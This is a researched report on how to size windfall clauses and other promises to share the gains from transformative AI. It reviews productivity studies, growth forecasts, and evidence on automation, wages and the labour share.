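# Sizing windfall clauses and compute-based revenue-sharing promises for gains from transformative AI

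## What a promise to share AI gains consists of

A promise to share AI gains is a commitment to hand over part of the money if artificial intelligence makes its owners extremely rich. Some AI companies and founders have made such promises voluntarily, and economists and politicians have proposed others that a government would impose. Most concern transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most or all economically valuable work and so change the whole economy. The AI gain is the extra yearly output due to AI, whoever receives it.

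The proposals fall into several types. Under a windfall clause, a company binds itself in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A profit cap limits what investors can take out of a company and sends the excess elsewhere. A founder's pledge commits a person's own fortune. Charges on compute (the chips, data centres and processing time that train and run AI), electricity or tokens (the units of text or other data that sellers use to measure and bill for AI use) apply whether or not anyone makes a profit. Compute-sharing schemes hand out processing time itself, or part of the revenue from chips. Equity schemes give the public shares in AI companies, often through a public wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that holds assets and spends or pays out part of the returns. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* describes two American versions of this idea, Senator Bernie Sanders's equity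 tax and the voluntary government stakes that President Trump is exploring.

### Why the gain may pass workers by

Economists divide total income into a labour share, which workers receive as pay, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as machines, buildings and software. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the US labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began recording it in 1947. This record low is weak evidence about AI. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, for the view that the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI. The worry is about AI's future effect on the labour share.

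Suppose total income is 100 and workers receive 53. If AI doubles total income to 200 but the labour share falls to 25%, workers receive 50, which is less than before. Workers as a group lose income whenever their share shrinks by a larger factor than total income grows.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, set out why the share might fall that far. In their model, output comes from physical capital working together with thinking, and either people or AI can supply the thinking:

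Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Here Y is output, K is physical capital (including computers and robots), H is human cognitive work, and G combines the human and machine contributions. As long as some essential tasks still need a person, people remain the bottleneck, and labour keeps a substantial share in the long run however good AI becomes. Once AI can do every essential task, the labour share heads towards zero and the capital share towards one. By design, the model leaves market structure and preferences open. It also gives no dates or magnitudes, so it supports little beyond the direction of change.

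A shift from labour to capital would matter less if everyone owned capital. Each person has only one brain but can accumulate capital without limit and pass it down through their family. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything.

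### Why a company might sign early

A company that is not yet rich can promise a great deal at little cost. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a firm that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, at which point it would owe about $488 billion a year forever. The paper discounts those payments to their present value at roughly 10% a year and multiplies by the 1% chance, which puts the cost of the promise at $649 million. (At exactly 10%, the cost is nearer $1 billion.) For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave away $414 million that year.

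The legal case rests on the same reasoning, since American courts judge directors' decisions by what they were worth at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook issued to Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options later brought in more than $5.3 billion before tax. Paying that much to the head of a $100 million company would have been absurd, but the options were worth far less when Facebook issued them.

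The promise costs more, though, as a windfall becomes nearer and more likely. If the windfall in the 2019 example is ten years away and has a 50% chance of happening, the same promise costs about $940 billion. Investors in 2026 were already paying for something like a windfall. Funding rounds that spring priced OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion, and *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) uses these valuations to calculate the revenue each company would need. A company at that price can still promise to share, but it can no longer treat the cost as negligible.

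### The parts and the formula

Every promise of this kind has to settle whom it binds, what it measures (the base), the level at which payment starts (the trigger), the share that the payer then owes (the rate), who receives the money, and who can enforce it. The base, trigger and rate fix the size of the payment:

payment = rate × (base − trigger), if the base exceeds the trigger

payment = 0, otherwise

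If a company promises 20% of its yearly profit above $100 billion, it pays nothing on a profit of $90 billion. On a profit of $150 billion, it pays 20% of $50 billion, which is $10 billion, or a little under 7% of the whole profit. The 20% is a marginal rate, which means it applies only to profit above the $100 billion trigger. If it applied to the whole profit once the trigger was passed, a rise from $100 billion to $101 billion would create a bill of $20.2 billion, and the company would have a strong incentive to keep its profit at $100 billion. A promise can also have several brackets with rising rates, as an income tax does and as the best-known windfall clause does. The company then applies each rate to the profit within its bracket and adds up the results.

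A promised percentage means little unless its base is clear, and even a careful critique can mistake the base. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, by Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, considers a company whose profits equal 10% of world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It puts the company's payment under that clause's example brackets at about 1.81% of its profits. The payment is actually 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of the profits, so the paper's figure is too low by a factor of ten.

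The choice of base also determines how easily the payer can avoid the obligation. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, a longer report on the same proposal, use profit before income tax and want it consolidated across affiliates, so that a signatory cannot shift its earnings to a subsidiary. They also see merit in using market value, because managers would find it hard to push down without upsetting shareholders, although a company could then owe money in a year without profits. An ordinary tax on profit can miss the gains in a different way. In the British economy modelled in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), corporate tax reaches almost none of the lasting surplus from AI, because firms pay that surplus out as licence fees, which are deductible from taxable profit. A levy on AI revenue would reach it.

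O'Keefe and colleagues set their trigger as a fraction of world output because a fixed dollar sum would lose its meaning if the economy grew several times over. A promise of equity needs no trigger, since the shares are worth something at any price and their value rises with the company's. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund inside the company, subject to stockholders' approval.

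The rest of Anthropic's plan was much less definite. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had resolved how its sharing plans would work, how transparent they would be or who would choose the beneficiaries. Anthropic ruled out lobbying and political giving, and said that the fund might explore larger donations to nonprofits or payments to "specific populations". A reader can calculate what 5% of the shares is worth on any given day, but can't tell whether a displaced call-centre worker in Manila, for example, would receive any of it.

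Enforcing a promise depends on somebody having a legal claim. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) places the windfall clause between philanthropy, which can be inconsistent, and taxation, which the state manages. A company chooses whether to sign, but is bound once it does. In the 2020 design, the company contracts with the distributor, the body that receives the money and passes it on, so at least one organisation could sue if the company defaulted. A public statement alone gives nobody standing to sue. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight promises from 2023, none of them about sharing profits. It concluded that future commitments need clear definitions and some means of public verification to influence what companies do.

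### Rent and normal return

Whether a promise discourages investment depends on which part of a profit it takes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, define the normal return as the risk-adjusted return an investor requires before making a particular investment. Anything above that is rent. In AI, rent might come from market power or from owning something nobody can reproduce, such as a unique dataset.

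Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, and its investors would build it for a return of $10 million a year. If it earns $30 million a year, $10 million is normal return and $20 million is rent. A levy that takes half of the rent leaves the investors with $20 million, twice what they needed, so they still build. But if a data centre earns exactly $10 million, a levy of 20% on all returns leaves $8 million, and the investors put their money somewhere else. In principle, then, nearly all of the rent could be taken through a levy or a promise without deterring investors from building.

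Rent is hard to distinguish from pay for taking risk, and this is a serious problem in a business as risky as AI. Suppose a $10 billion investment has a one-in-ten chance of paying $110 billion and otherwise pays nothing. On average it pays $11 billion, a 10% return, which we can suppose is just enough to attract investors. The winner's $100 billion profit is pay for taking a risk that ends in total loss nine times out of ten, even though it looks like an enormous rent. Taking 20% of that profit would reduce the average payment to $9 billion, less than the amount invested, so nobody would make the investment.

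Korinek and Lockwood point to a theoretical remedy, a cash-flow tax that treats gains and losses alike. If the state bore 20% of the $10 billion outlay and took 20% of whatever came back, investors would put in $8 billion and expect $8.8 billion, still a 10% return. They add that such symmetry is difficult to put into practice. A windfall clause lacks it because it collects from the winners without compensating the losers.

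The trigger in a windfall clause protects the normal return, but only crudely. A trigger set in dollars, or as a fraction of world output, ignores how much capital a company has invested. A company with $10 trillion of data centres and a normal return of 10% would earn $1 trillion a year without any rent. Raising the trigger would exempt that company, but it would also exempt genuine rents.

### The capture share

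Firms can share only the money they receive. The capture share is the part of the AI gain that becomes profit at the firms bound by a promise. The rest goes to other companies, to workers through higher pay, or to customers through lower prices. Peterson gives the example of a drug that a company discovers using AI. The AI developer might earn only its usual fee for access to the model, or it might have negotiated royalties or a stake in the business. In either case, firms that own the factories and distribution networks may keep much of the profit.

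The capture share multiplies everything else in the formula. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gain is $10 trillion a year and the capture share is 5%. The bound firms, treated as one company, then make $500 billion. A promise of 20% of what they make above $100 billion yields $80 billion, or 0.8% of the gain. Without the $100 billion trigger, the 20% rate would still yield only $100 billion, or 1% of the gain.

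Nobody knows what the capture share will be, but AI companies' valuations imply a rough guess. Peterson calculates that to justify their spring 2026 valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need yearly revenue of $2.79 trillion in ten years on demanding financial assumptions, or $733 billion on generous ones. At the cash margins he assumes, that would leave between $290 billion and $700 billion a year after costs, taxes and investment, though the companies may never earn that much.

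A low capture share is bad when the gain goes to owners whom the promise does not bind. Growiec and colleagues' model points to this outcome, since in the long run scarce hardware earns nearly all the income and AI software earns almost none. But if competition among developers drives prices down, customers receive the gain without any promise. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* treats this as a real alternative to a levy, though it leaves no rent to tax.

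### Three standards for size

Whether a promise is large enough depends on what it is for, and people who argue about the size of these promises often judge them by different standards.

One test is adequacy, which is whether the promise pays as many dollars a year as workers have lost. If the workers in the last example had lost $2 trillion a year in wages, the $80 billion would replace 4% of it. Timing matters too. Huang and Manning's central objection to the windfall clause is that it pays only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. Many people could lose their wages well before any one company earned 1% of world output.

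A promise to share gains also affects incentives, both for investment, as above, and for safety. Developers who expect the winner to take everything have a reason to release a system before they have tested it properly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals and finds that splitting the prize equally between them removes the motive to deploy early just to get in first. The paper proposes the windfall clause as a way to split the prize, but its model shares the prize between competitors, whereas a clause that sends the money to charity gives nothing to the company that comes second.

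The last test is acceptability, or whether firms will sign the promise and then keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues list goodwill, easier hiring and a lower risk of hostile regulation or expropriation as reasons to sign. They also want signatories to stay competitive with rivals that have not signed. That favors a high trigger and moderate rates, which mean smaller payments. Keeping the promise may be harder than signing it. Huang and Manning doubt that a company earning more than 1% of world output could be held to a contract it had come to dislike. The 2020 report's partial answer is to require small payments well before the windfall. A company that had been paying for years would struggle to argue in court that it never meant to be bound, and the distributor would have had some practice at spending the money.

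## How large the gains are: productivity studies and growth forecasts

Published estimates of the gains from AI range from about 1% of annual output to several times current world output. The lower estimates start from measurements of people doing particular tasks with and without AI.

### Measurements at work

The best evidence comes from programming, because developers took up AI early and their tools log most of what they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double each engineer's accepted pull requests (proposed code changes). The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

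AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two alternative methods put the effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate the gain because it grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but productive developers may use AI more.

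The company also paid for AI tools without limits, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry. Its spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At the later rate, Anthropic would receive more than $10,000 a year per developer.

A pull request is an intermediate step toward a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the effect of AI tools through to software releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 180% more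 commits (saved bundles of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions of a program.

Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, explains that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, since they cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, the rise in commits was 140%. The gain shrinks again once software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but in every marketplace they found no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months. Their data exclude software that companies build for internal use, where the results could differ.

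Fewer studies cover other kinds of work. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. The teams made 11,024 ads. Teams with an AI agent made 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text, while all-human teams made better images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review in which gains on single tasks usually ranged from 20% to 60% in controlled studies, and from 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces.

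The gains have been much smaller over a whole working day. Fisher (2025) reported on a survey in which the average saving was 2.8% of working time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day (*Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?*). *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reports that the economists Humlum and Vestergaard found only small effects of chatbots on earnings and hours in Danish administrative data. Both results date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the agents the software company was using in 2026.

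### Why task gains shrink on the way to final output

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If AI cuts the time a task takes by 28%, and that task fills a tenth of the day, the day gets 2.8% shorter.

A second reason is that AI speeds up some steps but not the ones that follow. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by using AI for review as well. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse changes more often than before, but the study could not measure the value of the additional code.

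Economists call the slow steps weak links. How much they hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are only useful in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage of software development and the human effort at the next. Suppose there is a single stage where code and human review count equally:

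output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × review^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Code, review and output all start at 1. If AI doubles the amount of code and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises output by 26%, and even an infinite amount would add almost nothing more. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows how a huge increase in code can lead to a modest increase in releases.

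This ceiling holds only while people do the reviewing. If AI can also review code reliably, the ceiling depends on whichever step still needs a person.

### From tasks to the whole economy

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) set the pattern for estimating the gain to a whole economy. It relies on Hulten's theorem, an accounting result from 1978. If a task that makes up 2% of the economy becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2% more with the same resources. Economists call output relative to the labour and capital used total factor productivity, or TFP. Acemoglu's formula multiplies four numbers:

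TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs to Acemoglu's forecast. He assumed that 20% of tasks, by value, are exposed to AI and that 23% of those will be profitable to automate within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of the economy. He also assumed that AI saves 27% of labour costs on these tasks. Labour is 53.5% of their total cost, so each task becomes about 14.4% cheaper. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over a decade.

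Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues used similar inputs for three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, and present the scenarios as illustrations of what different assumptions imply.

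| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | substantial | extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that AI takes on | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.30* | 0.45* | 0.80* |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

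Korinek and colleagues express the saving as a fall in the logarithm of cost. A fall of 0.80 means the same spending produces 123% more output.

Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value than Acemoglu for every input. Their share of exposed tasks is three times his, the share worth automating is 2.2 times as high, and the saving is 1.5 times as high. None of these changes looks extreme by itself, but together they raise the estimate tenfold.

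Experiments can test the saving per task more directly than the other inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment that measured how productivity gains on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks grow as AI models improve. It projects an average gain of 175% per task over the coming decade and, using Acemoglu's framework, an increase of about 20% in the economy's productivity.

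The higher gain per task can't produce the 20% estimate alone. Replacing Acemoglu's 27% with 175% and keeping his other inputs gives 4.3%, so the estimate must also assume that AI affects much more of the economy. The 175% is also a gain in output per hour, not a cost saving. A worker who produces 175% more per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64%, and a 64% saving in Acemoglu's formula gives only 1.6%. The formula is designed for small changes, where this distinction hardly matters.

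Acemoglu expected low savings because most of the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he thought AI would save less on tasks that depend on context. In an early draft, adjusting for this lowered his estimate from 0.71% to 0.55%. The current version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites an October 2026 interview in which he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived sooner than he anticipated but maintained that businesses were still slow to use them in production. His estimate of the saving per task therefore looks too low for 2026, but his doubts about adoption are harder to dismiss.

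### Growth forecasts and measured productivity

Higher TFP accounts for only part of the increase in output, because a more productive economy also tends to invest in more capital. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the total effect on US gross domestic product (GDP) in the three Korinek scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks and GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of tasks and GDP is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the work and GDP is 32% higher.

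Other recent estimates mostly lie between the modest and substantial scenarios. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries, which adds up to between 4% and 14% over ten years. Some forecasts from early in the AI boom were higher. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two from 2023, which put the extra growth at 1.5% a year (Goldman Sachs) and 2.8% a year (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek).

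In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues also report new US forecasts, collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in each group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts from government and business.

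In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. The usual long-run forecast is 1.7%, and ten years of growth at 3.5% would leave the economy 19% larger than ten years at 1.7%. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The disagreement may therefore continue even as AI improves, until its effects appear in economic statistics.

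US productivity growth has picked up, but it isn't yet close to the larger scenarios. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Single quarters are unreliable, as *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) points out, and the Bureau's first estimate for this one was 3.6%. Productivity was up 2.4% from a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947.

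It is unclear how much of this comes from AI. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, concluded in March 2026 that revised figures for the whole economy were starting to show gains from AI. Daco, the EY-Parthenon economist, thinks the gains so far predate AI. If AI explained the entire difference between the latest yearly figure of 2.4% and the previous cycle's 1.5%, it would be adding 0.9 points of growth a year. The substantial scenario needs about 1.3 points a year if the gain is spread evenly over six years, and the extreme one needs about 4.7. Both scenarios could still happen, because they assume AI takes over a growing share of work, and much of the gain would come late.

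### What separates a few percent from explosive growth

In all of these estimates, people still do much of the work. Acemoglu's formula could not describe explosive growth even with the most generous inputs, because it treats AI as something that makes today's tasks cheaper. If AI could do every task, every task were worth automating and labour costs fell to zero, the formula would give a gain of 53.5%, which is labour's share of costs. In models of explosive growth, AI adds to the workforce, and the economy can produce more AI.

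The simplest version is an economy where machines make more machines without any help from people:

output = A × K

In an ordinary economy, additional machines become less and less useful because there aren't enough people to work with them. If each unit of machinery, including the computers that run AI, instead produces the same amount A per year however many there are, growth doesn't slow in this way. An economy that reinvests a fraction s of its output and loses a fraction d of its machines to wear each year then grows at a rate of sA − d. With A at 0.4, half of output reinvested and 5% of machines wearing out, growth is 15% a year for as long as those numbers hold. Korinek, in slides on the Bank of England's website, describes an AI economy that grows at such a rate alongside a human economy, where inputs such as the "human touch" remain scarce.

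Growth could be faster still if AI also did the research, because a larger economy could afford more AI researchers, whose discoveries would make it larger again. Karger and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Trammell and Korinek of models in which this feedback keeps raising the growth rate. If an economy doubled in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on, it would become infinitely large within twenty years. That is impossible, so something outside these models, such as a limited supply of energy or land, would have to slow growth.

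The main objection is again the weak-link argument, now applied to the whole economy. Suppose making something takes ten hours of work, spread over tasks that are all essential. If AI does five of those hours, people can double output by moving to the remaining five. If AI does nine, they can make ten times as much, but no more than that. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the Anthropic scenarios, emphasises this constraint in work that *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews.

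Weak links don't rule out explosive growth if AI keeps removing them. When people still have to do one hour of work in ten, output can reach at most ten times today's level. When they have to do only one hour in a hundred, the limit rises to a hundred times. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites another 2026 model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

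The crucial assumption is whether AI and robots can take over every task essential to production, research and building more machines. If they can't, even very capable AI may add only a few percentage points to annual growth. This helps explain the economists' 3.5% forecast, since AI in the "rapid" scenario surpasses people at *most* tasks, and the remaining tasks could limit growth. Regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing businesses could also delay its use.

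Nobody has data from an economy in which AI does nearly all the work, so forecasts for such an economy are largely judgments about these assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu, in a 2024 review that Karger and colleagues summarise, give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour. Korinek has modelled an economy of this kind in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year.

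### The range of AI gains

The table below turns these estimates into yearly gains. It assumes that the whole world gains the same percentage as the United States, which probably makes the first three figures too high, since poorer countries have fewer of the office jobs that current AI affects most. The last row assumes that output grows at Korinek's 18% a year for ten years, compared with 2% a year without AI.

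If AI makes an economy 32% larger, the gain is 24% of the new total. This difference matters for any promise whose trigger is a fraction of world output, because that output already includes the AI gain. For every $100 trillion that the world would have produced without AI, the gains in the table come to $1.5 trillion, $8.3 trillion, $32 trillion and about $330 trillion a year.

| AI gain | Compared with world output without AI | As a share of actual world output | Source of the estimate |
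|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5% | 1.5% | Penn Wharton Budget Model for 2035, cited by Karger and colleagues |
| Middle | 8.3% | 7.7% | Substantial scenario for 2030 from Korinek and colleagues, with the GDP figure from Axios |
| High | 32% | 24% | Extreme scenario for 2030 from Korinek and colleagues, with the GDP figure from Axios |
| AI does nearly all work | about 330% | about 77% | Ten years at the growth rate in Korinek's 2024 model, cited by Karger and colleagues |

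## Who has received the gains from automation: wages, the labour share and owners

Most economists who study how the gains from automation are divided use a model that treats production as a list of tasks.

### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the model in papers from 2018 onwards. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. When automation lets machines take over tasks, people compete for the fewer that remain, which lowers demand for their labour (the displacement effect). But production also gets cheaper and the economy produces more, which raises demand for people in the tasks they keep (the productivity effect). Over time, new tasks appear that people do better than machines, and these restore some of the demand.

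Suppose an economy has 100 workers and ten tasks, and each task always receives a tenth of total spending. People do eight of the tasks. The wage is then:

wage = share of tasks that people do × output ÷ number of workers

Suppose an economy's output is 1,000 and 100 workers do eight of its ten tasks. The workers receive 80% of output, or 8 each, and the owners of the machines receive the remaining 200. If machines take over two more tasks and output rises by 10%, the workers receive only 60% of 1,100, and the wage falls to 6.6. Output would have had to rise by a third to keep the wage at 8. Workers therefore do worst when the machine is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it displaces them without adding much to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so". If two new tasks for people later replaced two of the machines' tasks, workers would receive 80% of 1,100,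 and the wage would be 8.8.

The example assumes that nobody builds more machines, although each machine now earns more than twice as much as before. In the last row of the table, investors keep building until the return on a machine falls back to its old level.

| | Output | Wage | Workers' total income | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 8.0 | 800 | 200 |
| Machines take over two more tasks | 1,100 | 6.6 | 660 | 440 |
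| Investors then increase the number of machines to 3.7 times the original | about 1,860 | 11.2 | about 1,120 | about 740 |

The same automation can therefore cut the wage by 17.5% or raise it by 40%, depending on how willing savers are to fund more machines. Textbook growth models assume that savers will supply any amount of capital at the same long-run return, so the productivity gain eventually goes to workers. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) drops this assumption. In its model, people hold more wealth only if it earns a higher return, so automation permanently raises returns and wages can stagnate.

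Interest rates fell for most of the period Moll and colleagues study, which seems to count against their argument. They respond by separating safe assets, such as government bonds, from productive ones, such as businesses, and find that returns on the productive assets rose. They conclude that automation explains part of the growth in income and wealth inequality.

Theory doesn't settle whether automation's displacement effect or its productivity effect on wages is larger. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they collect data. In this model, wages eventually stop growing if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because the two effects cancel out. If tasks are good substitutes, people keep enough of them for wages to continue rising.

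### Wages and profits since 1980

The main historical evidence for displacement is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and country of birth. For each group, they estimated how much of its work in 1980 was in routine jobs in industries that later automated quickly. They compared this exposure with the change in the group's real hourly wage from 1980 to 2016.

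Groups more exposed to automation fell behind. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute between 50% and 70% of the change in the US wage structure to this pattern, which persists when they control for market power and the decline of unions. Some groups also lost in absolute terms. After inflation, men without a high-school diploma earned less per hour in 2016 than in 1980. But comparing groups can show only relative losses, so Acemoglu and Restrepo need their model to estimate how automation affected the average wage. In that model, large changes in inequality accompany modest productivity gains.

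Other economists explain the falling labour share by the growth of very profitable firms. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, used US census records of individual businesses from 1982 onwards and found that the share fell mostly because sales moved to firms that already paid out little of their income as wages. Suppose one firm pays 70% of its income to workers and another pays 40%. If the first firm earns 80% of the industry's income, labour's share is 64%. If the second firm then grows to earn as much as the first, labour's share falls to 55%, even though each firm still pays workers the same percentage of its income.

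*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average US markup, the percentage by which a product's price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Critics reply that the rise is much smaller if the cost includes overheads such as marketing. This problem would be acute for AI because a model costs a lot to develop but little to run for one more customer, so a high markup might only be paying back the development cost.

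The two explanations can both be true, since the firms that automate best may also be the ones that grow. But they imply different capture shares, because a promise that binds a few very profitable firms would miss the wages that thousands of ordinary firms save by automating.

### Measuring the labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of the US labour share for the third quarter of 2026 was 53.0%, another record low. That is higher than the 52.8% Crosby reported for the second quarter, so the Bureau must have revised the earlier figure upward. Such revisions are common. The Bureau lowered its first-quarter figure from the preliminary 54.1%, reported by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), to 53.7%. A change of a few tenths of a point between quarters means little, but the long decline is much larger, from above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century.

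The figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of US GDP. It leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and the value of living in a home one owns. Self-employed people's income is harder to classify because it is partly pay for work and partly a return on what they own, such as a plumber's van and business. The Bureau has traditionally assumed that the self-employed earn the same hourly wage as employees. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the fall they studied to this method.

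The measured labour share also depends on whether software counts as an expense or an investment. Suppose a company produces output worth 100 and pays 60 in wages, including 10 to programmers who write software for its own use. If accountants treat the software as an ordinary expense, the labour share is 60%. If they treat it as an investment, output rises to 110 and the labour share falls to 54.5%, though nobody's pay has changed. US statisticians adopted the second method for software and later for research. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, conclude that this change accounts for the whole long-run decline in the US labour share.

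That makes the labour share a poor measure of what workers have lost to automation, though the decline is real, since companies own their software and earn money from it. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad among the other causes of the decline.

### What generative AI has done to jobs and pay

The best-known evidence on generative AI comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore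 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, using a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. By the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The gap comes from less hiring rather than more departures. Base pay barely changed, though the data omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

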